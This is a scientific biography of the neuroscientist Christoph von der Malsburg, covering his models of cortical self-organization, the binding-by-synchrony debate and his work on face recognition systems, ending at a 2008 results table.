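# Christoph von der Malsburg: a scientific biography

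## Physics training and the Göttingen years, 1942 to 1987

Christoph von der Malsburg is a German physicist who became a theorist of the brain. His best-known work concerns how the brain wires itself and how it marks which active cells represent parts of the same object or thought. The second question is now called the binding problem. He also helped develop early software for recognising faces.

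Von der Malsburg was born in Kassel on 8 May 1942 and studied physics in Göttingen, Munich and Heidelberg. He did the experimental work for his doctorate at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, according to the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS) profile *Christoph von der Malsburg*. Heidelberg awarded him the degree in 1970 for a thesis on the mass of the negative pion, a short-lived particle much lighter than a proton. He then joined the neurobiology section of the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen, where he stayed for 17 years, according to Academia Europaea's *Christoph von der Malsburg* (2014).

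A few terms help explain his work there. A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to other neurons. The fibre meets another neuron at a connection, or synapse, and connections differ in strength. An excitatory connection makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold, so what a network does depends largely on its connection strengths. Under Hebbian learning, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both its ends are active together.

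### The 1973 model of the visual cortex

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Many of these neurons responded to a bar or edge of light only when it had a particular orientation. Neurons stacked under one point of the cortical surface shared a preferred orientation, and neighbouring stacks tended to prefer similar ones. The only explanation proposed at the time was that the genes specify the circuit.

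In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* (1973), von der Malsburg doubted that genes specify the cortex's wiring in full. They would need to contain an immense amount of information to determine where every branch of every incoming fibre attaches. A fixed circuit was also hard to reconcile with experiments in which young kittens' surroundings changed what their cortical neurons responded to. In *Toward Understanding the Neural Code of the Brain*, a 2021 retrospective on his own papers, he estimated that genes hold about a gigabyte of information, while a full list of the brain's connections would take roughly a petabyte (a million gigabytes). He explains the difference by noting that a short procedure can generate a structure that would take a very long list to describe.

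The 1973 model simulated such a procedure. Its cortex had two flat sheets of cells, 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory, and its retina had 19 cells. Each retinal cell sent a fibre to each of the 169 excitatory cells, with starting strengths drawn at random and then scaled so that every cortical cell received the same total strength.

Connections within the cortex followed a fixed pattern. An excitatory cell excited its immediate neighbours and nearby inhibitory cells, which in turn inhibited excitatory cells slightly further away. As a result, cells tended to fire in small clusters.

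Nine patterns, each switching on seven of the 19 retinal cells, stood for bars of light at different orientations. For each pattern the computer ran the network for 20 time steps, until the activity had nearly settled, and then adjusted the connections from the retina. Where an active fibre met a firing cortical cell, the connection grew by

Δs = h × A × E

where A is the fibre's signal, E the output of the cortical cell and h a small constant, 0.05 in the standard run. This is Hebbian learning, and on its own it would let connections grow for ever. So after each change the program scaled all the retinal connections into that cell back to their old total. One connection could gain only at the expense of others.

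This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a cortical cell has four incoming fibres with strengths 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 1. A bar of light activates the first two fibres with a signal of 1 each, and the cell fires with an output of 2. With h at 0.05, both active connections grow by 0.10, giving strengths of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The total is now 1.20, so the program divides each strength by 1.20, giving 0.33, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.17. The cell is now more sensitive to this bar, which will deliver 0.58 instead of 0.50 the next time it appears, and less sensitive to a bar that falls on the other two fibres, which will deliver 0.42 instead of 0.50.

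Before learning, 70 of the 169 excitatory cells responded to two or more separate ranges of orientation. After 20 rounds through the nine patterns only eight did, and after 100 rounds only one did. Over the same period, the number of cells with a single range rose from 87 to 118 and then to 147. Neighbouring cells also came to prefer similar orientations, and in some rows the preferred orientation rotated steadily from one cell to the next. The program contained no explicit rule for this ordering, which arose because cells in a cluster fire together, and so strengthen connections from the same retinal pattern, and because the clusters for similar bars overlap.

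Although the starting point was random, about half the cells already had a single preferred range before training, because neighbouring bars share retinal cells. Since every fibre reached every cortical cell, a fibre's position on the retina made no difference inside the model. Von der Malsburg stated that only the overlaps between patterns mattered, not their geometry.

He also tried to disrupt the network. He added random input large enough to mask the differences between patterns, and after 20 rounds the responses to a repeated bar still varied far less than at the start. He tripled the strength of twelve connections in a trained network. Ten returned most of the way to their original strength during 40 further rounds, while the other two led to cells that never fired, so they never changed. Patterns unlike the training set drew weaker responses. He compared this with what happened to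 kittens that Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper had raised among stripes of one orientation, which became virtually blind to contours at right angles to the stripes.

This was an early case of what von der Malsburg calls network self-organization, in which neural activity changes connections and the changed connections reshape the activity until the wiring pattern becomes stable. He has said that it is not a typical case, because the input patterns dominate the outcome and many of the connections never change.

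In 1974 Wiesel and Hubel reported ordered orientation columns in monkeys that had never had visual experience. This conflicted with the model, which needed structured images on the retina to produce its map. In the 1973 paper, von der Malsburg had cited evidence that many neurons in very young kittens already have a loose orientation preference, and noted that half of the model's cells had one before training. But loose preferences in scattered cells do not amount to the kind of orderly map that Wiesel and Hubel found.

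Several theorists then tried to explain how the map could form without vision. Ralph Linsker in 1986 and Kenneth Miller in 1992 each published a mechanism, but von der Malsburg objects that both depend on a regularity that real fibres, which are rather scattered, do not have. He finds the model he published with Anna Grabska-Barwinska in 2008 most convincing. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and in the model these waves supply the structured input that the 1973 simulation took from bars of light. The model keeps the loop between activity and connections and changes only the source of the activity. The map's function remains unclear, and he now calls the subject a "scientific backwater" because only some species have such a map.

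### Retinotopy, with Willshaw and Häussler

David Willshaw came to the Göttingen institute in 1973 and brought with him a debate about the origin of retinotopy, the orderly wiring that connects neighbouring points of the retina to neighbouring points in the brain. Some researchers attributed it to chemical markers that guide the fibres, others to electrical activity. Von der Malsburg recalls that he first ardently supported the activity theory, converted to markers after what he calls a revelation, and finally accepted from the experiments that both play a part.

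The model that he and Willshaw published in 1976 uses neural activity to organise the connections between two sheets of neurons, the retina and the tectum (a visual centre in the midbrain). At first, fibres link the sheets only loosely, with a rough chemical guide to direction. Neurons in the retina fire spontaneously, and because each excites its neighbours, the firing occurs in local clusters. The fibres carry this activity to the tectum, where short-range excitation again gathers it into a cluster. Connections between the two clusters then strengthen, while other connections from the same retinal neurons, or to the same tectal neurons, weaken.

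Repeating this process many times orders the wiring. Two retinal clouds that overlap share some neurons, and those neurons help strengthen connections to both of the corresponding tectal clouds. This favours overlap between the tectal clouds too, so neighbouring retinal neurons end up connected to neighbouring tectal neurons. The process can still go wrong if separate patches of the map each become orderly but do not fit together. Starting with large clouds and diffuse connections, and gradually shrinking both, lets the overall layout settle before the detail.

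In 1977 the two men published the marker induction theory, a version in which the fibres carry molecular signals instead of electrical ones. As in the electrical version, the signals shape the connections, which in turn shape where the signals go. Extensive simulations followed in 1979, and by von der Malsburg's account they covered the full range of seemingly contradictory experiments then available. In his view, chemical gradients set the boundary conditions, and the interaction between fibres and their signals determines the final pattern.

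Alexander Häussler, a Swiss mathematician who joined the institute as a postdoctoral researcher, then helped von der Malsburg reduce all this to a compact set of coupled differential equations, published in 1983. The equations give the growth rate of every connection as a function of the others. Their analysis begins with a linear stability test to determine which small deviations from a given wiring will grow and which will fade. These deviations can be broken down into broad and fine modes, much as a sound breaks down into low and high frequencies. The nonlinear part of the equations links the modes so that the broad ones guide the fine ones, which describes mathematically the gradual sharpening seen in the simulations. Häussler died shortly after finishing the work. Von der Malsburg and later co-workers continued to use the equations, which are now called the Häussler equations.

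According to von der Malsburg, the groups who had argued over retinotopy reached a clear conclusion and dispersed, and their work left little trace in textbooks. This is one participant's view, though he cites reviews of the field from 2011 and 2013. It explains some of the impatience in his later writing, where he holds that neuroscience neglects the process that produces most of the brain's wiring.

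### The 1981 report and the binding problem

How the brain's wiring arises is a separate question from how a wired brain represents a thought at a given moment. The conventional answer to the second question is that each neuron stands for something, and the set of active neurons is the content of the mind.

Suppose one neuron stands for John, one for Mary and one for loving. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same three neurons, so the set of active neurons doesn't show who loves whom. Von der Malsburg considers the usual solutions, in which a single neuron stands for the whole sentence, or separate neurons stand for John-as-subject and Mary-as-object. Either removes the ambiguity, but then what the brain has learned about John-as-subject does not carry over to John-as-object, and people make that transfer without effort. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this kind of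 objection to neural network models in 1988.

Von der Malsburg had raised the underlying complaint seven years earlier in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), an internal report of the Göttingen institute. He traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to one deficiency, its inability to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that they represent parts of the same object. This binding problem arises as much in seeing a scene as in understanding a sentence, since the brain has to keep the edges of one object apart from the edges of the object behind it.

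His remedy combined binding by synchrony with rapidly changing synapses. In binding by synchrony, neurons that represent parts of one thing fire within a few thousandths of a second of each other. How strongly a neuron fires still indicates whether its feature is present, while the timing of its spikes indicates which group it belongs to. He also proposed that synapses switch between a conducting and a non-conducting state within fractions of a second, controlled by correlations in the firing. In this form of Hebbian learning, which is fast enough to be part of thinking, cells that fire together become temporarily connected, and the connections help keep them synchronized.

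In *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), von der Malsburg credited Charles Legéndy (1970) and Peter Milner (1974) with mentioning synchrony before him, but presented his 1981 report as the first full formulation of binding as a general phenomenon.

### A simulated cocktail party

The report was abstract, and few neuroscientists took it up at first. Von der Malsburg and Schneider (1986), in *A Neural Cocktail-Party Processor*, applied the idea to a concrete problem, following one speaker in a noisy room. The inner ear splits sound into frequencies. When two people talk at once, their frequencies are mixed together, and the listener has to sort them into two voices before making out any words.

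The simulation had 20 excitatory cells, one for each frequency component, and a single inhibitory cell that represented a whole pool. Each of the two voices had ten components, which switched on and off together, independently of the other voice. This shared timing was the only clue to which components belonged to the same voice.

An excitatory cell responded to steady input with a series of bursts and pauses. Mutual excitation drew the bursts of different cells together in time, while the inhibitory cell limited total activity and delayed late bursts further. If one voice began a single time step (about a millisecond) after the other, the delay grew with each burst until the two groups fired in strict alternation. Meanwhile, connections strengthened between cells that burst together and weakened between cells that did not. After 1,000 steps, or about a second, the network had split into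 two tightly connected blocks.

These blocks acted as a short-term memory. When both voices later started at exactly the same moment, all 20 cells burst together for a while and then separated into the correct groups, usually within 80 to 100 steps. With the connections still in their resting state, the network could not separate voices that started together, because it had no way to tell two voices from one. When the voices were unequal, with 14 components in one and six in the other, the network needed a longer delay between them to separate them.

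Other parts of the brain could then attend to one voice by bursting in step with it, which von der Malsburg and Schneider compared to viewing something with a stroboscope. They called the model "only a caricature", left out overlapping frequencies, and acknowledged that it required a kind of rapid synaptic change that physiologists had not yet found. The model led to one practical application, a method that Avery Wang, a visiting student, developed for extracting a single voice from background sound.

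### The dispute over synchrony

Evidence for binding by synchrony seemed to arrive quickly. In 1988 Reinhard Eckhorn and colleagues, and soon afterwards Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, reported rhythmic, synchronised firing in the visual cortex of cats. The most striking result came when Gray, Singer and their co-workers compared recording sites about seven millimetres apart. Firing at the two sites was most strongly correlated when one long bar crossed both receptive fields (the patches of the visual field to which the neurons respond). The correlation was weaker with two separate bars moving in the same direction and weakest when the bars moved in opposite directions, roughly as binding by synchrony predicts.

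Opposition grew in the United States in the early 1990s. Anthony Movshon, a neurophysiologist at New York University, organised a critical symposium in 1993, and the argument peaked in a special issue of *Neuron* in 1999. In that issue, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) attacked both the theory and the data in *Synchrony Unbound*.

Their most basic objection was that synchrony could at best signal a grouping. It does not explain the hard part, which is how the brain works out which edges belong to which object. In a picture of overlapping arrows, two edges may line up and share a colour but belong to different arrows. Assigning them correctly takes knowledge of surfaces and objects that the primary visual cortex, where much of the synchrony had been found, does not seem to have.

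They also doubted that a neuron could detect the signal. If a neuron receives input from ten others, each firing at random ten times a second, the chance that three more spikes arrive within five milliseconds of any given input spike is about 1.4 per cent, so a coincidence of four would be meaningful. But a real cortical neuron has between 3,000 and 10,000 inputs, and they estimated that it receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends. Practically every spike therefore coincides with others within five or ten milliseconds, and the neuron cannot pick out the meaningful coincidences.

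Shadlen and Movshon pointed out that the famous long-bar result rested on two published cases. Singer's group and a few others found rhythmic firing at about half their recording sites, while most other laboratories found it at 2 to 5 per cent. Many of the animals were under anaesthesia, and none of the experiments securely linked synchrony to what an animal perceived. So they proposed a test in which a monkey would see overlapping arrows, one end of one arrow would light up briefly, and the monkey would have to look to the other end of the same arrow. If the theory was correct, two neurons should synchronise more when the edges they responded to belonged to the same arrow than when they belonged to different arrows.

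Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt continued to defend synchrony, and in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999) they argued that it may even be necessary for awareness. Later experiments mostly produced evidence against the synchrony theory. In *Does Neuronal Synchrony Underlie Visual Feature Grouping?* (2005), Palanca and DeAngelis recorded from area MT, a part of the visual cortex concerned with motion, and found that synchrony between spikes depended little on whether features belonged together. Slower electrical signals from groups of cells did show an effect, but it was small compared with the variation between recording sites. Pieter Roelfsema, who had worked with Singer on synchrony in the 1990s, has since proposed a rival mechanism. In his account (Roelfsema 2023), neurons that represent one object raise their firing rates, and the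 increase spreads through the object's representation, as attention does, until all its parts are bound.

Von der Malsburg concedes that the demonstration Movshon demanded never came, and that many colleagues regard binding by synchrony as discredited. He complains that they then dropped the binding problem too, and that the other half of his 1981 proposal, the fast-changing connections, had been entirely absent from the literature. He suspects the connections were neglected because their strength is already hard to measure in a working brain, and moment-to-moment changes in it are even harder to measure.

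He has a point, since Shadlen and Movshon argue almost entirely about spikes and their timing. Their objection that synchrony marks a grouping without computing it is also somewhat weaker against the 1986 model, where the firing and the changing connections compute the grouping together. But that network had 21 cells and one very helpful clue, and it would do poorly on the overlapping arrows.

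## Los Angeles, Bochum and face recognition, 1987 to 2007

Von der Malsburg left Göttingen for the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles, where he became professor of computer science, neuroscience, physics and psychology. His speaker profile for the Rise of AI conference dates the move to 1987, while Academia Europaea dates it to 1988. From 1990 he divided his time between USC, where he directed the Laboratory for Computational and Biological Vision, and the Ruhr University in Bochum, where he was professor of systems biophysics. He gave up both posts around the time he moved to Frankfurt. Academia Europaea gives 2006 as his last year in Bochum, and FIAS gives 2007.

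In Bochum, von der Malsburg founded the Institut für Neuroinformatik with Werner von Seelen, another researcher on neural information processing, and was its director for a time. At Bochum, "neuroinformatics" means the study of information processing in nervous systems and its use in machines. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Bernstein Node Bochum*, the institute was independent from 1989 until 2021, when it joined the university's new Faculty of Computer Science.

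The Institut für Neuroinformatik still combines the two halves of its original purpose. In Bernstein Feature's *In der Zukunft denken* (2019), Gregor Schöner, who leads one of its groups, explained that most artificial neural networks turn an input into an answer, whereas the Bochum researchers want neural processes to handle planning, memory, decisions and movement as well. One of their examples is a robot that must identify the right object when told to "grasp the red object to the left of the blue one". Laurenz Wiskott, once von der Malsburg's doctoral student, now leads another of the seven groups listed in the institute's *About the Institute*.

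### Dynamic links and a gallery of 87 faces

Von der Malsburg based the dynamic link architecture on the fast-changing connections described in his 1981 report. In this model of the brain, connections switch on and off to express structure, such as which features of an object lie next to each other. Face recognition was a hard test of the model because a face's image changes whenever the face turns, smiles or shifts across the picture, and different people's faces share the same basic layout.

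In *Distortion Invariant Object Recognition in the Dynamic Link Architecture* (1993), Lades, Vorbrüggen and colleagues explained how dynamic links could be used to recognize faces. In their scheme, an image domain responds to the current picture, and each point in it has a set of neurons for different local features. A model domain stores faces in the same format. Each feature neuron in the image domain connects to every neuron in the model domain that represents the same feature, whatever its position. The corner of an eye is therefore connected at first to many wrong places as well as the right one.

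Two numbers describe each connection. The first, T, is its permanent strength, which changes only slowly through learning. The second, J, is the connection's effect at a given moment, and it lies between zero and T. J rises when the signals of the two neurons fluctuate together and falls when they fluctuate in opposite directions. Without correlation, it drifts back to a resting value. The connections also compete, so they cannot all grow at once.

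Suppose that a small block of neighbouring neurons in the image fires together, along with a block in a stored face. If the two blocks are in corresponding places, many connections link them, and these strengthen one another. Repeating this process across the whole face removes the wrong connections until each image point has one partner and neighbouring points have neighbouring partners. The Göttingen model of retinotopy works in much the same way, except that here the ordering would take place during a glance rather than as the brain develops.

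Lades and colleagues wrote a conventional program for the recognition tests because a fully neural version did not suit the computers of the day. Their method, elastic graph matching, stores an object as a net of local image features and stretches the net to fit a new image.

The features come from 40 filters, known as Gabor wavelets, in five widths and eight orientations. Each filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its border, and it responds strongly to edges or textures of similar width and direction. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond in a similar way. The 40 responses at one point form a list called a jet. To compare two jets, the program multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the vector lengths of both jets. The result is 1 for a perfect match. Doubling a picture's contrast doubles every entry in its jets, but the division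 cancels this out, so the similarity doesn't change.

A stored face was a grid of 7 by 10 points, laid over a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, with a jet at each point. To compare it with a new picture, the program looked for the grid position and shape with the lowest cost:

C = λ × (sum of squared changes in the links) − (sum of jet similarities)

The links are the lines between neighbouring grid points, and λ sets the stiffness of the grid. The program first slid the whole grid, without bending it, until it sat roughly on the face. It then moved single points by small random steps and kept each step that lowered the cost. The best value of λ for faces was 0.00003. With distances in pixels, changing one link by five pixels adds 25 × 0.00003, or 0.00075, to the cost. A point will move if the gain in similarity is larger than the total cost added by its links. A perfect fit of all 70 points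 would have a cost of −70, and one typical match reached −67.

The group photographed 87 people and stored one frontal picture of each. The test pictures showed the same people either turning their heads by 15 degrees or grimacing. Because the program found a best match even for a stranger, the group accepted a match only if its score was clearly better than all the others. They used the pictures of turned heads to set the thresholds for acceptance just high enough to rule out every false acceptance, and found that the same thresholds worked for the grimaces.

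The program correctly identified and accepted 88 per cent of the turned heads and 84 per cent of the grimaces. It rejected matches that were too uncertain, and without this rule it would have been right 98 and 97 per cent of the time. A simpler program that slid whole pictures over one another reached 48 and 51 per cent under the same rule. Elastic matching also identified office objects in 13 of 14 test pictures, after the group made the net stiffer. One search through the 87 faces took about 25 seconds on a machine with 23 processors.

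These were good results for the time, though the lighting was constant and each picture contained only one object. They support the idea of storing an object as a flexible net of features. In *Face Recognition by Dynamic Link Matching*, Wiskott and von der Malsburg (1996) used a model closer to the original theory to address the separate question of whether neurons match such nets through dynamic links.

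### Elastic bunch graph matching

The 1993 program had to fit every stored face separately to every new picture, which becomes impractical with thousands of faces. In *Face Recognition by Elastic Bunch Graph Matching* (1997), Wiskott, Fellous, Norbert Krüger and von der Malsburg replaced this with a single fitting step.

They first replaced the rectangular grid with a net whose points sit on landmarks such as the pupils, the corners of the mouth and the tip of the nose. At each landmark they then stacked jets from about 70 different faces. The stack for an eye might include jets from open and closed eyes, and from men's and women's eyes. They called each stack a bunch and the whole net a bunch graph.

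When the program fits this net to a new face, it picks the best jet from each stack independently. The left eye may match one person in the collection and the mouth another, so 70 faces can represent far more than 70 people, including people outside the collection. Wiskott and colleagues had to place the landmarks by hand on the first faces and correct the program's early attempts, but once the stacks were large enough, it could process new pictures by itself.

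They also used the phase of the filters' responses, which the 1993 program had ignored. Phase describes where a filter's stripes fall relative to those in the image, while the magnitude of the response changes slowly from one pixel to the next. For a filter with stripes four pixels apart, a shift of one pixel changes the phase by a quarter of a cycle, so phase is a sensitive measure of position. But a shift of five pixels gives the same phase as a shift of one, so the program used coarser filters, with stripes up to 16 pixels apart, to determine which shift was correct. In a test against landmarks checked by hand, the average error fell from 5.2 pixels without phase to 1.6 pixels with it.

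To fit the net, the program first searched coarsely for the face, then adjusted the net's size and proportions, and finally moved the individual points. When face size varied widely between pictures, it did the whole procedure twice, once to find the size and once to find the landmarks. This took less than 30 seconds. The program then compared the new net with each stored one by averaging the similarity of the jets at matching landmarks. It left out phase, because including it made recognition worse, and ignored differences in the shape of the net. Comparing one face with 250 others took less than a second.

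Wiskott and colleagues tested the system on pictures from FERET, a US military face recognition programme. Each gallery held pictures of 250 people, one per person, so a random guess would be right 0.4 per cent of the time.

| Stored pictures | Test pictures | Right person first | Right person in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Frontal, different expression | 98% | 99% |
| Right profile | Left profile, mirrored | 84% | 94% |
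| Right half-profile | Left half-profile, mirrored | 57% | 81% |
| Frontal | Half-profile | 18% | 44% |
| Half-profile | Frontal | 17% | 38% |
| Profile | Half-profile | 12% | 32% |
| Half-profile | Profile | 9% | 27% |

The 98 per cent came from an easy test. Wiskott and colleagues wrote that the two frontal pictures of each person differed so little that any face recognition system should do well on them. On a harder set of 108 people from Bochum, some of whom had a hand or hair over half the face, the new system recognised 91 per cent despite a change of expression, 94 per cent with the head turned by 11 degrees and 88 per cent with it turned by 22 degrees. The older system had scored 92, 97 and 85 per cent on the same pictures. The bunch graph made recognition much faster but no more accurate overall, as its inventors had expected.

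The low scores in the table arose because the half-profiles in the database varied between about 40 and 70 degrees of rotation. The program often matched a frontal picture to the wrong person at 40 degrees rather than the right person at a larger angle, because turning the head changed the jets more than swapping the person did. Thomas Maurer and von der Malsburg tried to correct for this by calculating how a jet changes as the head rotates. On a gallery of 90 people, this raised recognition of half-profiles from 36 per cent to between 50 and 53 per cent. Krüger's method of giving more weight to the most reliable landmarks raised average recognition across different poses by less, from 19.8 to 26.3 per cent.

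Other students worked on related problems. Rolf Würtz's Bochum thesis, *Multilayer Dynamic Link Networks for Establishing Image Point Correspondences* (1994), dealt with matching points in an image to points of a stored object. In a 2006 paper, Jochen Triesch, Eckes and von der Malsburg applied elastic matching to cluttered scenes seen by a pair of cameras. Joachim Buhmann, a co-author of the 1993 paper, had by then moved to the University of Bonn.

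### The US Army test and PersonSpotter

The FERET programme also ran independent tests, which the US Army Research Laboratory helped organise. Its database eventually held 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 2000, *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*). The organisers kept part of it secret so that developers could not tune their programs to the test pictures.

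Ten programs, most of them from universities, took part in the final round in 1996 and 1997. The USC group entered a system called Dynamic Link Architecture. Only the USC group and the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attempted the fully automatic version, in which a program has to find the face itself. The other entrants received the position of the eyes.

The evaluation identified three top performers, from MIT, the University of Maryland and USC, although the German press reported that Bochum had come first, ahead of MIT. The easiest part of the test used frontal pictures with a change of expression, the kind on which the bunch graph had scored 98 per cent. The hardest part used pictures taken about a year and a half or more after a person's first session.

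The Bochum group presented its work to the public as PersonSpotter, a system that picked out faces in video and compared them with stored portraits. It used colour, movement and depth to separate a person from the background, and a coarse net to estimate the size of the face and the direction of gaze. After confirming that it had found a face, it identified the person from landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. It could process up to eight people a minute.

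Reports in 1998 said that such a system would soon make car parks and underground stations safer, but Jan Vorbrüggen, one of its developers, said that it reached its limits in crowded scenes. Bettina Sokol, the data protection commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia, already considered the way it collected personal data a new level of intrusion, and warned of misuse.

### Honours, 1989 to 2003

Academia Europaea elected von der Malsburg in 1989, to its section on the human mind and its complexity. The Neural Network Council of the IEEE gave him its Pioneer Award in 1994, and he was president of the European Neural Network Society in 1995 and 1996. He received the Karl Heinz Beckurts Foundation's award in 1998 and the Hebb Award of the International Neural Network Society in 2003. Academia Europaea connects these prizes, and the Körber Prize, with his pioneering models of self-organization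 in the visual system.

Von der Malsburg received the Körber Prize in 2000 for a joint project on the perception of shape in technology with insights from nature, according to the winners' list in the Körber-Stiftung's *Körber European Science Prize 2023* (2023). He shared it with Rodney Douglas, Amiram Grinvald, Randolf Menzel and Wolf Singer. Singer's recordings had been central to the dispute over synchrony.

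### ZN Vision and Eyematic

Von der Malsburg co-founded two companies that sold this technology, one on each side of the Atlantic. ZN, short for Zentrum für Neuroinformatik, started in Bochum and later became ZN Vision Technologies. Its first face recognition product was a door lock. Wolfgang Konen, who had co-written the 1993 paper, led the lock's development and described how it worked in *Optische Zutrittskontrolle mit ZN-Face* (Konen, 1994).

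A visitor typed a secret number or inserted a card, then looked into a half-silvered mirror with a camera behind it. ZN-Face compared the picture only with the face stored for that number or card, which is much easier than identifying a stranger in a crowd. The comparison took three seconds on an ordinary PC, while earlier versions had needed 20 seconds on 20 parallel processors. On the 87 faces from 1993, the system wrongly rejected about 9 per cent of authorised people when Konen set it to admit no impostors. With two stored pictures of each person, both kinds of error fell to zero, though he cautioned that up to 1 per cent was more realistic. He expected to sell the system to banks and nuclear power stations, for indoor use only, because direct sunlight could interfere with it.

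In March 2003 the American company Viisage agreed to buy ZN. Viisage told shareholders in its *Proxy Statement* (2003) that its own strength was searching large databases, and ZN's was checking individuals and analysing surveillance video. It paid almost entirely in its own shares, worth about $22 million in December 2003. The two firms completed the deal in January 2004, as reported in Security Sales & Integration's *Viisage Completes Merger With German Biometrics Firm* (2004). ZN later became the face recognition development division of another American company, L1 Identity Solutions. Von der Malsburg had brought many of his ideas to market through ZN, but by 2008 he had left the business.

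His role in Eyematic, the Los Angeles company, is less clear. FIAS and Academia Europaea both call him a co-founder. The company started in 1997, and a Los Angeles Business Journal profile about four years later named Orang Dialemah and Hartmut Neven among the founders, but not von der Malsburg. Neven had taken his doctorate with von der Malsburg in Bochum and then worked at USC. Dialemah and Neven seem to have run the company day to day.

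Eyematic's software tracked facial features through an ordinary webcam and transferred a user's expressions to an animated figure. The Japanese company Omron used Eyematic's technology in door security, and the car supplier TRW licensed it to detect whether a passenger was sitting in a safe position before a crash. Neven recalled in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity, Part 3* that the animated figures did not succeed. He then started Neven Vision, which built on the same facial tracking. Google bought that company in 2006 and had his team add face recognition to Picasa, its photo-organising program. By then Neven had moved some way from his teacher's approach. He told Xconomy that his group had bet early on machine learning rather than hand-designed models.

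### The Mainz station trial

From October 2006 to January 2007 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office tested face recognition at Mainz central station. Three systems searched the passing crowd for 200 people whose pictures the police had entered beforehand. One of the systems came from Bosch and L1 Identity Solutions, ZN's successor. The systems found at best 70 per cent of the targets. Jörg Ziercke, the head of the police office, judged the technology unfit for practical use and shelved the project.

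Face recognition still did not work in a moving crowd, the problem Vorbrüggen had pointed to in 1998. It did work at passport desks, where people pass one at a time in good light. Von der Malsburg partly blamed the companies that paid for development, which in his experience lost interest in improving the technology once they had a product to sell. In 2008, aged 65, he said he did not expect to live to see software search for terrorists on its own.

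That was too pessimistic about the technology. Face recognition now relies on deep learning. A many-layered artificial neural network learns from millions of photographs which features distinguish one person from another, whereas the Bochum group had chosen its filters and landmarks by hand. Police in London and elsewhere now scan crowds for wanted people in real time, although officers still check a match before acting on it.

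## Frankfurt and a theory of the neural code, 2007 to 2023

In 2007 von der Malsburg became a Senior Fellow at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies. He also coordinated the Bernstein Focus Neurotechnology Frankfurt, which Academia Europaea describes as an effort, funded by the German Federal Ministry of Research, to develop a computer-based visual system. The ministry funded a sister project in Göttingen from 2008 to 2013, according to the University of Göttingen's *Bernstein Focus Neurotechnology (BFNT) Göttingen*, and the Frankfurt project probably ran over a similar period. A general visual system was still a long way off when von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe wrote *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022), in which they could cite only simple demonstrations of a network that recognises objects wherever they appear.

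The International Neural Network Society made him a fellow in October 2015, and in August 2017 he joined the scientific advisory board of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, according to FIAS. A list published by GÉANT (2020), the European research network, shows him still on the board in June 2020, alongside Wolf Singer. He wrote the 2022 paper as a visiting professor in Zurich, where Thilo Stadelmann and Benjamin Grewe work. The paper acknowledges the "catalytic effect" of the Mindfire Foundation, a Swiss organisation that promotes AI research, but mentions no post for him there.

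### Two models of face recognition

In Frankfurt he returned to a weakness in the neural face recognition model he and Wiskott had published in 1996. That model had a sheet of 10 by 10 neurons for each stored face and a sheet of 16 by 17 for the picture, with a jet at each neuron. Dynamic links between the sheets self-organized into a map, as in the 1993 scheme.

A cloud of activity wandered across each sheet and produced the firing that drove this sorting. The cloud kept moving because neurons inhibited themselves after they fired. A larger, slower cloud gradually settled on the part of the picture that contained the face.

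Von der Malsburg estimated that real neurons would need 5 to 10 milliseconds to form each cloud, and he calls that optimistic. Recognising one face would take 10 to 100 seconds, which implies at least a thousand clouds. Wiskott pointed out in his notes on his project with von der Malsburg that people recognise objects in about 150 milliseconds. He also found that a much simpler matching method recognised faces about as well, and he moved on to networks in which signals only pass forward. He thought the slow process might still be useful where time matters less, such as sorting memories during sleep.

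The model was slow because it worked out its connections afresh for every picture. In *A recurrent dynamic model for correspondence-based face recognition*, Wolfrum, Wolff, Lücke and von der Malsburg (2008) kept a complete set of connections permanently in place and only selected among them. Philipp Wolfrum described this model at length in his Frankfurt doctoral thesis, *Information Routing, Correspondence Finding, and Object Recognition in the Brain* (2008).

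The 2008 model samples the picture at 20 by 20 points, and each stored face has 48 landmarks. Each pair of picture point and landmark has its own control unit, a group of neurons that opens or closes the link between them. A control unit becomes more active when the features at its picture point resemble those expected at its landmark. It also supports control units that belong to neighbouring landmarks and point in nearly the same direction, so that the open links form a smooth map.

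At first all the stored faces are equally active, and the network compares the picture with their average, which is enough to find roughly where the eyes and mouth are. As the control units for poor matches switch off, the features that get through form a clearer and better-placed face. This face excites the stored faces that resemble it, so the average shifts towards them and becomes sharper, which further improves the placing. In the end only one stored face remains active.

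All this takes about 80 milliseconds, though some pictures need a second or third cycle. The figure depends on how fast groups of neurons are assumed to react. A cycle lasts 400 time units, and Wolfrum set the unit at 0.2 milliseconds, citing simulations of spiking neurons. With a unit of one millisecond, the same cycle would take 400 milliseconds, which is too slow for human vision but far faster than the 1996 model.

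Wolfrum tested the model on the FERET pictures, with 1,196 people in the gallery.

| Test pictures | 2008 model | Best system in the FERET evaluation | Average system in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, different expression | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Up to 18 months later | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| More than 18 months later | 26% | 52% | 22% |

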